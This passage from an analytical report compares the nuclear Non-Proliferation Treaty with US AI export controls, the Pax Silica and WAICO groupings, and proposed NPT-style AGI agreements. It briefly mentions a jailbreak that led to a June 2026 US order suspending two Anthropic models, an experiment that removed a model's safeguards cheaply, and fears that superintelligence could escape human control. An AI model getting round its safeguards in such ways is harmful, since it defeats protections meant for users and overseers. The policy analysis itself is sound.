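Technical difficulty stopped or delayed several governments that wanted a bomb. Libya bought centrifuges from Abdul Qadeer Khan's network but never built a working plant with them. But difficulty cannot explain why Germany, Japan and Sweden held back, and North Korea, one of the treaty's poorest members, overcame it.

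Threats to withdraw American help have had mixed results. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* examines American efforts in the 1970s to keep Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan from acquiring plants to make nuclear fuel. Cleary blames the uneven results partly on Washington, which often put other interests first, and partly on conditions in those countries that diplomacy could not change. South Korea gave up a French reprocessing plant in 1976 after the United States put their security relationship in question. Pakistan, which depended less on the United States, kept trying to acquire a plant.

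Sanctions also look less effective than they are, Miller argues in "The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions" (2014), because the governments that fear them most give way before anyone imposes them. The visible cases, such as Pakistan and North Korea, are those in which the threat of sanctions had already failed. The argument applies mainly to states that trade heavily with the United States or depend on it for defence.

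Allies that could have built nuclear weapons probably decided against it more because of their protector's support, and the threat of losing it, than because of the treaty. The treaty seems to matter more after that decision. It turns a policy that a new cabinet could quietly reverse into a public promise that inspectors check, and it gives neighbours warning if the promise is broken. For a state with no protector, such as South Africa in 1991, relations with its neighbours mattered more than the treaty. The treaty did not end any of the rivalries that had kept the late joiners out, though it could confirm that a rivalry had ended.

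Confidence in American protection has since weakened. Peh and Park observe that experts now discuss whether South Korea, Japan, Poland or Germany might seek nuclear weapons or the ability to build them quickly, and that the United States might have less will or means to stop its allies. These countries have the money and skill to build a bomb, and the United States would harm its own interests by imposing sanctions on them. If one of them lost confidence in its protector, American protection and pressure would do much less to restrain it than they did in the 1970s, so restraint would depend more on its treaty promise and its neighbours' reaction.

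## Unequal access to advanced AI in practice, 2025–2026

The non-nuclear-weapon states accepted their lower status by ratifying a treaty, but most countries with limited access to advanced AI never agreed to theirs, which results from US export rules. These rules cover chips made in the United States and many made abroad with American technology or equipment. A US regulation can therefore limit how many advanced chips a company in Warsaw or Mumbai may buy from a factory in Taiwan.

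### The Diffusion rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, released its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The framework, which commentators call the Diffusion rule, ranked all countries in three groups. The bureau argued that advanced models could help people without expert training build chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. In trusted hands the same models might improve healthcare and education, so the bureau wanted them to spread, but under American conditions.

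The administration also had a commercial aim. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

| | Favoured countries | Capped countries | Restricted countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and 18 named partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | All others, including India, Pakistan and Israel | China, Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, such as Iran |
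| Advanced chips | No licence for most of the group's own companies | Licences normally granted up to a national cap, then refused | Licences normally refused |
| Weights of the most advanced closed models | Allowed under security conditions | Licences normally refused | Licences normally refused |

The caps were measured in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The text reprinted in AGORA's database of AI laws as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) allowed each capped country to receive chips totalling 790 million TPP under licence between 2025 and 2027, or roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a standard AI chip of the time. A government that gave the United States suitable assurances could get up to twice as many. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer needed no licence.

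A company could also apply for its own allowance, which rose to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in one country by 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that this allowance did not count against the national cap, so a capped country could in principle have far more chips than its cap.

But the company had to meet American security standards, remove advanced Chinese chips from its supply chain, report its chips and customers twice a year, and let American officials review its records on site. If it came from a capped country, its government also needed an arrangement with Washington. The checking was closer to the American visits to Dimona than to IAEA safeguards, because one government did it rather than an international agency.

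Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are needed to run a copy of it. The Diffusion rule controlled only the weights of closed models trained with more computation than was needed to match the best model whose weights were already public. Companies from capped countries could not normally obtain these weights, but they could still use the models over the internet. The NPT similarly bars most members from having nuclear weapons but promises them civilian nuclear technology.

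The favoured countries were also unequal among themselves. An American company with the broadest authorisation had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. Under the same authorisation, companies from the favoured countries could place no more than a quarter of their computing power outside the group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it.

India was in the middle group with Pakistan, despite two decades of strategic partnership with Washington and the 2008 waiver. So were Poland and Portugal, which are NATO allies, and 15 other members of the European Union. The Diffusion rule listed the favoured countries by name, whereas the NPT defines its upper class by a criterion, however arbitrary. A capped government therefore had no test it could work towards passing. *Computational Resource Control* (2025), from the Indian defence institute IDSA,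 concluded that countries in the middle group would have to align their policies with American export policy to get more computing power.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI diffusion rule. That month the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the administration told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised a replacement. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. The US government was thus officially arguing against formal tiers partly because lower-ranked countries would resent them, although the cost to American chip makers probably mattered at least as much.

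### The order of 12 June 2026

The Diffusion rule had left foreigners free to use American models over the internet. On 12 June 2026 the US government ended that freedom for two American models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government ordered the American AI company to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, saying it had to do so to ensure compliance. Its other models stayed available.

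Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. The government cited national security, but Anthropic said the letter gave no details. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that worked on Fable 5. Those safeguards were partly meant to stop users from getting help with cyberattacks.

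Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. It said the technique consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. According to the company, a demonstration had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which were already known and which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic argued that no leading developer could release anything if the government recalled models for jailbreaks this narrow. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

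Anthropic was defending its own product, and part of its statement supports the government. It conceded that perfect protection against jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, and that someone would probably find a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of a model's capabilities. Officials who believed this had some reason to act early. But a ban by nationality was a poor remedy, because an American could use the same jailbreak, and a British engineer working in California was no more likely to misuse it than her American colleague.

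Approved organisations regained access on 26 June, and the government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the episode an escalation in the American use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

While it lasted, the order created two classes, Americans and everyone else. Britain and Japan had been in the favoured group of 2025, but their citizens lost access along with those of China and Iran. A foreign business that relies on American models has no protection against such an order. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, has agreed to provide Anthropic's Claude models to 50,000 employees in 56 countries. The order did not cover most of those models, but another letter could.

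### Pax Silica and the Chinese-led organisation

Governments have responded to this dependence partly by joining groups. The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. PTI's *US Announces New 'Pax Silica' Initiative With 8 Nations* (2025) noted that the initial group included Israel and every member of the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) except India.

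India joined Pax Silica ten weeks later, on 20 February 2026, as its tenth signatory, according to News India Times' *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2026). *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Coalition To Secure Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Ahmad, 2026) reports that S. Krishnan, the senior official who signed for India, said what mattered was access to the technology and a large enough part in the supply chain "to make sure that we cannot be ignored". By then, India had waited almost ten years for admission to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

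On 15 November 2026 ten of the participants went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. In the text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), they agree on the need to protect sensitive technology whose theft or transfer would give hostile actors a military advantage or economic leverage. They also agree on the need to protect the infrastructure behind AI supply chains, such as ports, power and communications networks. They call this protection "a shared endeavor" and plan working groups to carry it out.

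The declaration does not oblige the United States to sell chips or keep any model available. In the preamble, the signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". The superpowers also first put their promises of disarmament and peaceful technology in the preamble of their 1967 draft of the NPT, and other governments got those promises moved into the operative text. The other governments that signed the declaration did not get the access language moved, and doing so may gain them little because the whole declaration is a statement of common understanding without binding duties.

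Israel's reasons for signing were more ambitious than the agreement's text. In Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*, Erez Askal, head of the AI directorate in the prime minister's office, said that real technological sovereignty requires deep alliances. He expected Israel to play a leading role in protecting computing and energy infrastructure. Israel's nuclear policy, by contrast, depends on other governments not discussing what weapons the country has.

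China has its own grouping, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says its purpose is international cooperation on AI and AI governance for the benefit of all humanity. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) reports that the founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia, and that WAICO is outside the UN system, although the UN Secretary-General attended the ceremony. Iran and Vietnam were among the countries that signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026).

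Pakistan was a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. Its Foreign Office hoped to help "bridge the global AI divide" and promote equitable access, according to Dawn's *Pakistan becomes founding member of World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation* (2026). Pakistan has not joined Pax Silica. The Tribune's *India joins US-led declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* reports that the group's founding declaration had 24 signatories in November 2026, and does not name Pakistan among them.

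| Country | Status under the NPT | Diffusion rule, 2025 | AI grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Non-nuclear-weapon state | Favoured | Pax Silica |
| Kazakhstan | Non-nuclear-weapon state | Capped | Both |
| Indonesia | Non-nuclear-weapon state | Capped | WAICO |
| Iran | Non-nuclear-weapon state | Restricted | WAICO |
| China | Nuclear-weapon state | Restricted | Leads WAICO |
| India | Outsider | Capped | Pax Silica |
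| Israel | Outsider | Capped | Pax Silica |
| Pakistan | Outsider | Capped | WAICO |

A country's status under the NPT is a poor guide to its access to AI, and its alignment with Washington explains more. China is a recognized nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, but the United States puts it in the lowest tier for access to chips. Japan is a non-nuclear-weapon state and is in the top tier. India and Israel never joined the treaty but now belong to an American-led group, while Indonesia has kept the treaty's rules and has no comparable place.

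Each side denies that it is dividing the world. At the launch of Pax Silica, the State Department said that the group was not meant to isolate any one country (VOA, 2026). Asked about the San Francisco Declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, which shows that governments do not yet have to choose. They might have to if either group starts to give its members real privileges. So far Xi Jinping has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses, new application centres and a shared weather system, none of which gives them a claim on Chinese chips or models.

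### The chip rule of November 2026

On the day of the San Francisco Declaration, American partners learned how little Pax Silica protects them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) dates the release of a new American chip rule to 15 November, while other law firms date it to 16 November. The rule took effect on 19 November and formally repealed the Diffusion rule, including its control on model weights, eighteen months after the government stopped defending it.

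The new rule is aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent computing power in third countries because they cannot import the chips. It requires a licence for advanced chips if the supplier knows they are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide more than 12 million TPP (only about 760 H100s) to companies from the restricted countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the requirement can also apply to chips a foreign data centre already has, if it later starts serving such customers. The supplier is expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, and a refusal to provide them counts as a warning sign.

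The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where advanced chips need a licence whoever the customer is. The United States suspects these five of letting chips reach China. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) puts the earlier number of countries at about 40. Pakistan was already among them and India was not, so the two countries, which the Diffusion rule had treated alike, were treated differently once it ended. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt in the five added countries but must report monthly. A Singaporean company in Singapore therefore needs a licence that an American competitor there does not.

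Singapore had just signed the San Francisco Declaration. The United Arab Emirates had just signed it too, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports another new licence requirement for that country, with an exception for approved entities. Israel had also signed, but Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for the status that would let factories ship their advanced chips without a licence unless Washington has already approved them individually. Indian designers can qualify because the United States moved India into a more favoured export group in 2018.

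Some of these restrictions have a good security reason. Banning Chinese companies from buying chips at home does little if they can rent them in Malaysia. The country licences are harder to defend to an ally, since they burden every local buyer for the conduct of a few. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that the Commerce Department used to advise that export controls did not cover renting out computing power, and had asked Congress for a new law, assuming it needed one.

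### South Asian opinion and the nuclear precedent

*Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026), a commentary by the Indian news agency IANS, suggests that if countries have to choose a side in this competition, the result could resemble the Cold War, with AI and semiconductors in place of nuclear arsenals. It describes the Cold War division as ideological and the new one as between technological sovereignty and dependence.

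This is opinion, and its comparison with arsenals is loose. A government needs new chips every few years, and a supplier can stop selling them, whereas a nuclear deterrent does not have to be bought again that often. A closer precedent is the end of American fuel shipments to India's Tarapur reactors after 1978. Indians who remember Tarapur have reason to doubt that a partnership with Washington guarantees supply, and the order of June 2026 is another reason.

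Other Indian comment treats access as a reward for good conduct. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said at the signing in February that the world now saw India as "a trusted country". Bush and Singh had similarly called India a responsible state in their joint statement of 2005. *Why did India choose Pax Silica over Board of Peace?* (2026), an explainer from the Indian news outlet DNA, contrasts India with Pakistan, which joined President Trump's Board of Peace but "was kept away" from Pax Silica. That phrase is DNA's interpretation, and it implies that Pakistan was excluded, but the explainer does not show that Pakistan had asked to join.

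Pakistan's Foreign Office has called for equitable access to AI. It did not mention nuclear weapons, but Pakistan had made a similar complaint about India's 2008 nuclear trade waiver. Pakistan has also turned to China again, which sold it reactors without a waiver and now leads the AI organisation that Pakistan helped to found. Jaswant Singh's old charge of "nuclear apartheid" would suit Pakistan's position on AI better than India's, since India has joined the group with the stronger technology.

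### Permissions instead of a bargain

The American measures create formal inequality because they give people and companies different rights according to nationality or location. Their legal form otherwise differs greatly from the NPT's, because the United States issued each of them alone. Foreign governments and companies could comment on the two chip rules but had no vote, and none of the measures required foreign ratification.

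The United States also owes other countries less under its AI export rules than the five nuclear-weapon states owe under the NPT. Those five states' promises were vague, but the Non-Aligned Movement can quote them at every review conference. No American export rule commits the United States to limit its own AI, share its benefits or keep supplying a country that has met its conditions. In 2025, a government subject to the Diffusion rule's caps could call the rule unfair or unwise but could not accuse the United States of breaking a promise.

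Unilateral permissions are much easier to change than the NPT's two classes, which have stayed the same since 1968. The Trump administration abandoned the Diffusion rule four months after its publication, and lifted the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in under three weeks. A low rank is easier to bear if it may not last, and governments can lobby for a better one. But a country can lose a high rank just as easily, which is a serious problem if it is planning data centres that take years to build and pay for.

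The lower-ranked countries have promised nothing in return either. No rule comparable to the NPT's Article II prohibits Indonesia from training the most capable AI model it can, or from buying Chinese chips to do so. The United States can make this slower and more expensive, as the nuclear suppliers did for India after 1974, but Indonesia would not be breaking a commitment.

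## Proposals to copy the treaty's bargain for AGI, and whether it transfers

Several researchers have proposed an agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that would go beyond one-sided American controls. Governments would accept limits and inspection in return for chips, models or money. The proposals copy different parts of the treaty, and few copy its division of states into two fixed classes.

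### Who could build and who would have to abstain

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) starts from the American chip controls and proposes an International AI Agency to develop safety and security standards, and a Secure Chips Agreement to enforce them. Members of the agreement would stop exporting large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any non-compliant state until it met the agency's standards. Companies in compliant states could import the chips and train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

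Belfield calls this an NPT for AI, but the proposal copies the treaty's export rule and omits its ban on acquisition. No member would have to forgo AGI because of its nationality. A state's access to chips would depend on how it regulates AI as a whole, so the closest nuclear precedent is the suppliers' 1992 rule on full-scope safeguards.

The plan has four stages. Exporters would first give each chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry, which could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors would then check at random that the chips had not gone elsewhere. Later chips would have built-in features to confirm their location or limit how many could work together. Members would cut off states outside the agency only in the last stage. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China.

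Belfield expects critics to say that the agreement, like the NPT, sets up "an unfair divide", and he names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as importers that might resent it. He replies that American controls already affect the whole world, and that his agreement would at least give a restricted state a way to regain access. That is an improvement on the present controls, but the exporters and their allies would still write the standard and judge who met it. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint project, which would eventually absorb the remaining projects. The partners would then form an upper class much like the treaty's, even if other compliant states could buy chips.

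*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes its title from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to the IAEA. Under its proposal, members would regulate frontier AI at home to a common safety standard. Those that gained most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South. Members would also act together to prevent non-members from developing or possessing high-risk systems, partly by controlling chip exports and access to cloud computing.

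The benefits could include subsidised use of models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe wants the recipients to shape these terms from the start, because some governments in the Global South feel that the IAEA's programmes fell short of their promise. Experts from a central organisation would inspect members, and members would review one another. Powerful governments would also use their own intelligence services. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to chips and models. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies could join.

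Chips for Peace reverses the treaty's treatment of members and outsiders. The NPT prohibits most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons but does not bind outsiders such as India. Under Chips for Peace, members could build powerful AI if they met the safety standard, and they would try to stop outsiders from building it, even though those states had not agreed to the restriction. A poor member might be unable to afford to build powerful AI, which would leave it less powerful than richer members, but it would have the same formal right to build as they did. Outsiders would be denied that right.

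A proposal by Emery-Xu and colleagues stays closer to the treaty. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, describes their "NPT+" as combining limited proliferation of advanced AI, norms for its use and ways of sharing the benefits. Hatz warns that any scheme based on a club of advanced states could deepen the division between countries. The review also cites Klein and Patrick, who discuss the treaty's promise of peaceful technology as a precedent but consider it inappropriate to copy any single institution and think a set of overlapping bodies more suitable. A government would then have to bargain separately for chips, models and safety advice, so the arrangement would not depend on any single exchange.

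Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reject the two classes in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, would probably escape human control and could cause human extinction. Their draft would apply the same prohibition to every party, including the United States and China, until developers could build such systems safely, which Scher and colleagues think might take decades.

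The agreement would limit training computation, measured in floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a chip performs. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone using between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so developers could no longer train models on that scale, though people could keep using existing ones. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The agreement would also forbid research that advanced towards superintelligence or made the limits harder to verify.

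The parties would have equal duties, but an executive council would govern the agreement, giving its members more say. The United States and China would be the first members, with room to add others. The IAEA has a milder version of this arrangement. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that 13 of the 35 seats on the agency's board go to states with advanced nuclear technology. The proposed AI council looks more exclusive, closer to the UN Security Council.

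| | Secure Chips Agreement | Chips for Peace | Scher and colleagues' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may build frontier AI | Companies in compliant states | Members' developers, if they meet the safety standard | Nobody above the limit |
| Who must abstain | States that do not comply | Non-members, from high-risk systems | Every party |
| What abstainers receive | Chips, once they comply | Shared benefits, if they join | Security, and AI infrastructure for permitted uses |
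| Who inspects | An international agency | Central experts, other members and national intelligence services | Coalition inspectors, with separate American and Chinese checks |
| Treatment of outsiders | No advanced chips | No chips, cloud computing or high-risk models | Export controls, sanctions and, if needed, disruption of their projects |

Under the Secure Chips Agreement and Chips for Peace, a state could leave the lower class by meeting a standard. The NPT doesn't allow this, because its cutoff date fixes which states count as nuclear-weapon states. All three schemes are harsher than the treaty on states that stay outside. If a state pursued AGI from outside, as India pursued the nuclear device it tested in 1974, the schemes would deny it the chips it needed. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the coalition might also disrupt its project.

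### Why a leader might share and a laggard might accept

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) uses a mathematical model to examine when a bargain like the treaty's could hold without anyone to enforce it. In the model, a leader and a laggard compete over time to develop a risky technology. Whoever deploys a new technology gets most of the benefit, but both bear the risk of an accident or misuse. The laggard can race, or agree not to pursue one kind of technology if the leader shares other discoveries. If either side breaks the deal, the other can go back to racing.

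When the reward for winning is high, the leader and the laggard can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. For example, suppose that winning is worth 100, and that racing also gives the laggard technology worth 5 more than the research costs. The leader's shared discoveries would be worth 30 to the laggard, and the leader would lose 15 by sharing them.

If the laggard is close behind and has a 40 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth 45 to it, so it refuses the offer of 30. With a 20 per cent chance, racing is worth only 25, so the laggard accepts. The leader also agrees, because it would rather give up 15 than run a one-in-five risk of losing 100. With a 2 per cent chance, the laggard would accept, but the leader risks so little that it offers nothing. The laggard then races anyway, because even a race it will almost certainly lose brings it useful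 technology.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing technology succeeds. A laggard that takes money and stops its research falls further behind, and once it can no longer catch up, the leader has less reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the money. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to honor the deal. Stafford and Trager find that these deals can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

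The model assumes that the leader can share something the laggard values that is distinct from what the laggard gives up. Nuclear power stations roughly meet this condition, although enrichment plants do not. With AI the two are harder to separate, because an AI model that writes software for a ministry can also help to build the next one. The laggard's threat to resume the race also works only until the leader wins, and the deal cannot enforce any promise about what the leader does afterwards.

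The gap between leader and follower is also hard to measure. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), another model of restraint in AI, assumes a follower that starts six months behind the leader. It distinguishes the calendar lag, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, from the catch-up time, which is how many months the leader could stop and still be ahead. The two differ if the follower advances faster or slower than the leader did. Two governments could therefore agree that one is six months behind but disagree about whether it would take three months or twelve to catch up.

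### An illustration of when a state stays in

The choice to join or remain in an agreement can be reduced to a comparison. A state stays if

B − C > pV − P

where B is the value of the shared benefits, C the cost of compliance, p the chance that the state succeeds in building the technology alone, V the value of success and P the expected penalties for trying. The numbers in the table are invented and show only how the parts interact. For nuclear weapons, B includes an ally's protection and the neighbours' promises not to arm.

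| Case | B | C | p | V | P | Staying (B − C) | Building (pV − P) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: industrial state with a protector | 30 | 5 | 80% | 40 | 25 | 25 | 7 | Stays |
| Nuclear: state with a nuclear-armed enemy and no protector | 10 | 5 | 80% | 80 | 25 | 5 | 39 | Builds |
| AGI: others soon catch up with the winner | 60 | 20 | 5% | 100 | 25 | 40 | −20 | Stays |
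| AGI: the winner's lead keeps growing | 60 | 20 | 5% | 1,000 | 25 | 40 | 25 | Stays |
| AGI: growing lead, better chance of success | 60 | 20 | 10% | 1,000 | 25 | 40 | 75 | Builds |
| AGI: growing lead, half the benefits available without joining | 30 | 20 | 5% | 1,000 | 25 | 10 | 25 | Builds |

The protected industrial state, which resembles West Germany or Japan, would stay even if it were certain to succeed at building, because staying is worth 25 to it and building would be worth 15. When an AGI lead keeps growing, the state leaves if its chance of success is above 6.5 per cent. Generous benefits do little to offset a prize that large. The sponsors of an agreement would do better to lower the state's chance of winning or convince it that the prize is smaller than it thinks.

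The risk of disaster can reduce the expected value of building AGI. Suppose a government believes that AGI would be worth 1,000 but that its own project would add a one-in-ten risk of a disaster costing 10,000. The expected value of success is then zero, so the state would stay in the agreement however likely its project was to succeed. Scher and colleagues expect other countries to join once they understand the risks better, which assumes that governments will reason this way. This reasoning holds only if a government thinks that its own abstention reduces the risk. If others are going to build AGI anyway, one more project may seem to add little danger.

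The formula treats each state as deciding alone, but governments watch one another. If several states leave, the rest benefit less from staying, because part of the benefit was other countries' restraint.

### A line that keeps moving

Other governments can usually detect and date a nuclear explosion, but AGI may arrive without any comparable event. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even an old and crude weapon transforms its position. They argue that the value of AI rises gradually with performance, as the value of engines and electricity did. They accept that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, but call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

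The proposals draw their line by the amount of computation used to train a model, rather than by a date as the treaty does. When Belfield wrote, 10²⁶ operations had emerged as the threshold for extra scrutiny, and he expected governments to raise it over time so that it covered only the largest models. Scher and colleagues set the threshold for their ban a hundred times lower, at 10²⁴, and want to be able to change it because better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same amount of computation. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need.

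Members of a two-class AGI agreement would therefore need to revise the line between the classes every few years, and whoever controlled the revisions would decide which states were in which class. The NPT's cutoff date may be arbitrary, but because it is fixed, the treaty's parties have not had to argue repeatedly over where to draw the line.

The negotiators of the 1960s also divided states into two classes after all five nuclear-weapon states already had the bomb. An AGI treaty would have to make that division earlier to be of much use, while several governments could still hope to be in the privileged class. They would be giving up a future place in that class, which is harder than accepting a status they already have. The same uncertainty might make an equal ban more attractive, since a government that doubts it will build AGI first may prefer that nobody builds it. The leading country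 has the least reason to prefer a ban, and Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead.

### Chips, companies and inspectors

The strongest argument for copying the treaty is that advanced AI, like nuclear weapons, depends on a scarce physical input. Belfield reports that between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each type of dual-use item the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies. Nearly all of these companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips are also hard to stockpile because new generations soon make them obsolete.

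Horowitz and Kahn argue that chips are not equivalent to plutonium or enriched uranium. A bomb needs one of those materials, while a developer with fewer or older chips can partly compensate with better algorithms. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if nobody can get the goods elsewhere. Smugglers have already taken advanced chips to China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own. In their view, export controls can delay the spread of the technology but cannot stop it.

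Chip smuggling threatens a low limit on computation more than a high one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At the price given by Scher and colleagues, that would buy about 5,000 H100s. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, a plausible rate, together they would reach the proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations in about six days and 10²⁶ in about nineteen months. Leaks of this size would hardly help a state compete at the frontier, but they could defeat a ban set at the lower limit unless inspectors found the chips quickly.

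Inspectors would also have less to examine. In North Korea, samples from a plant showed roughly when it had separated plutonium. An ordinary chip gives off no radiation and keeps no comparable trace of what it has computed. Designers could build in a record of use, but O'Keefe warns that nobody yet knows how well such mechanisms would withstand a well-funded adversary. Hatz reports that Baker, who studied how nuclear arms control is verified, is more hopeful, but his hope depends on governments concentrating on chips and developing the methods in advance. He thinks the difficulties with AI could then become manageable. The IAEA needed more than a decade after its founding to agree on its standard inspection rules, and governments may not have that long with AI.

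Inspectors would mainly monitor private companies, whereas the nuclear powers' weapons programmes belonged to governments. One advantage is that regulators would, Belfield expects, need to watch only five to ten large companies. But a government may be lenient towards a company it sees as a national champion, and O'Keefe admits that his plan works best when states regulate their industries in good faith. Making governments restrain their own AI projects would be harder still.

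Companies also have secrets to protect. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention partly because they might expose proprietary information. The convention still has no formal inspections, and it failed to detect a secret Soviet weapons programme. A government could weaken an AI agreement in the same way to protect its AI companies' trade secrets.

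This secrecy becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts. In the model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), an AI company's new capabilities become visible to its rival only when it deploys them. A longer wait before deployment lets a company build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking an agreement to slow down more tempting. Stafford and Trager find that imperfect monitoring may be tolerable, but late monitoring could leave the other side unable to respond effectively. Inspectors would have to see models inside the companies before release, which is more intrusive than counting chips.

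### Models that anyone can copy

Unlike a reactor supplied to a government, an AI model can be copied over the internet. Many developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run and modify the models without the developer's permission. According to Gomes, the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. In February 2026 the Chinese developer Qwen released its Qwen3.5 family, which included smaller models and compressed versions that people could run on their own machines.

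Open models reduce what a leader can offer. If a country can download a model that is good enough for its hospitals and ministries, it has less reason to accept inspection in return for a slightly better one. This is the last case in the table above, where getting half the benefits for free leads a member to defect. Horowitz and Kahn make the related point that if open models can do most business and military work, governments have less need for large stocks of controlled chips, and controlling the few companies at the frontier achieves less.

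The size of this effect depends on how far the copies trail. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. *Agreements Have a Clock* still used six months in November 2026, but as a starting assumption in its model rather than a measurement. These figures compare leading developers and do not separate open models from closed ones, but some of the closest followers, including DeepSeek and Qwen, publish weights that anyone can copy. By comparison, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States and did not publish the design.

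A lag of a few months matters less for a tax office than for a cyberattack or a race to AGI. An agreement could therefore leave ordinary models alone and restrict only systems with dangerous abilities, as O'Keefe suggests. But once someone publishes a model's weights, no inspector can recover them, and users can remove the model's safeguards cheaply. Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards from a closed commercial model with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. Leaders would therefore have to protect the weights of any dangerous model from theft and withhold them from customers.

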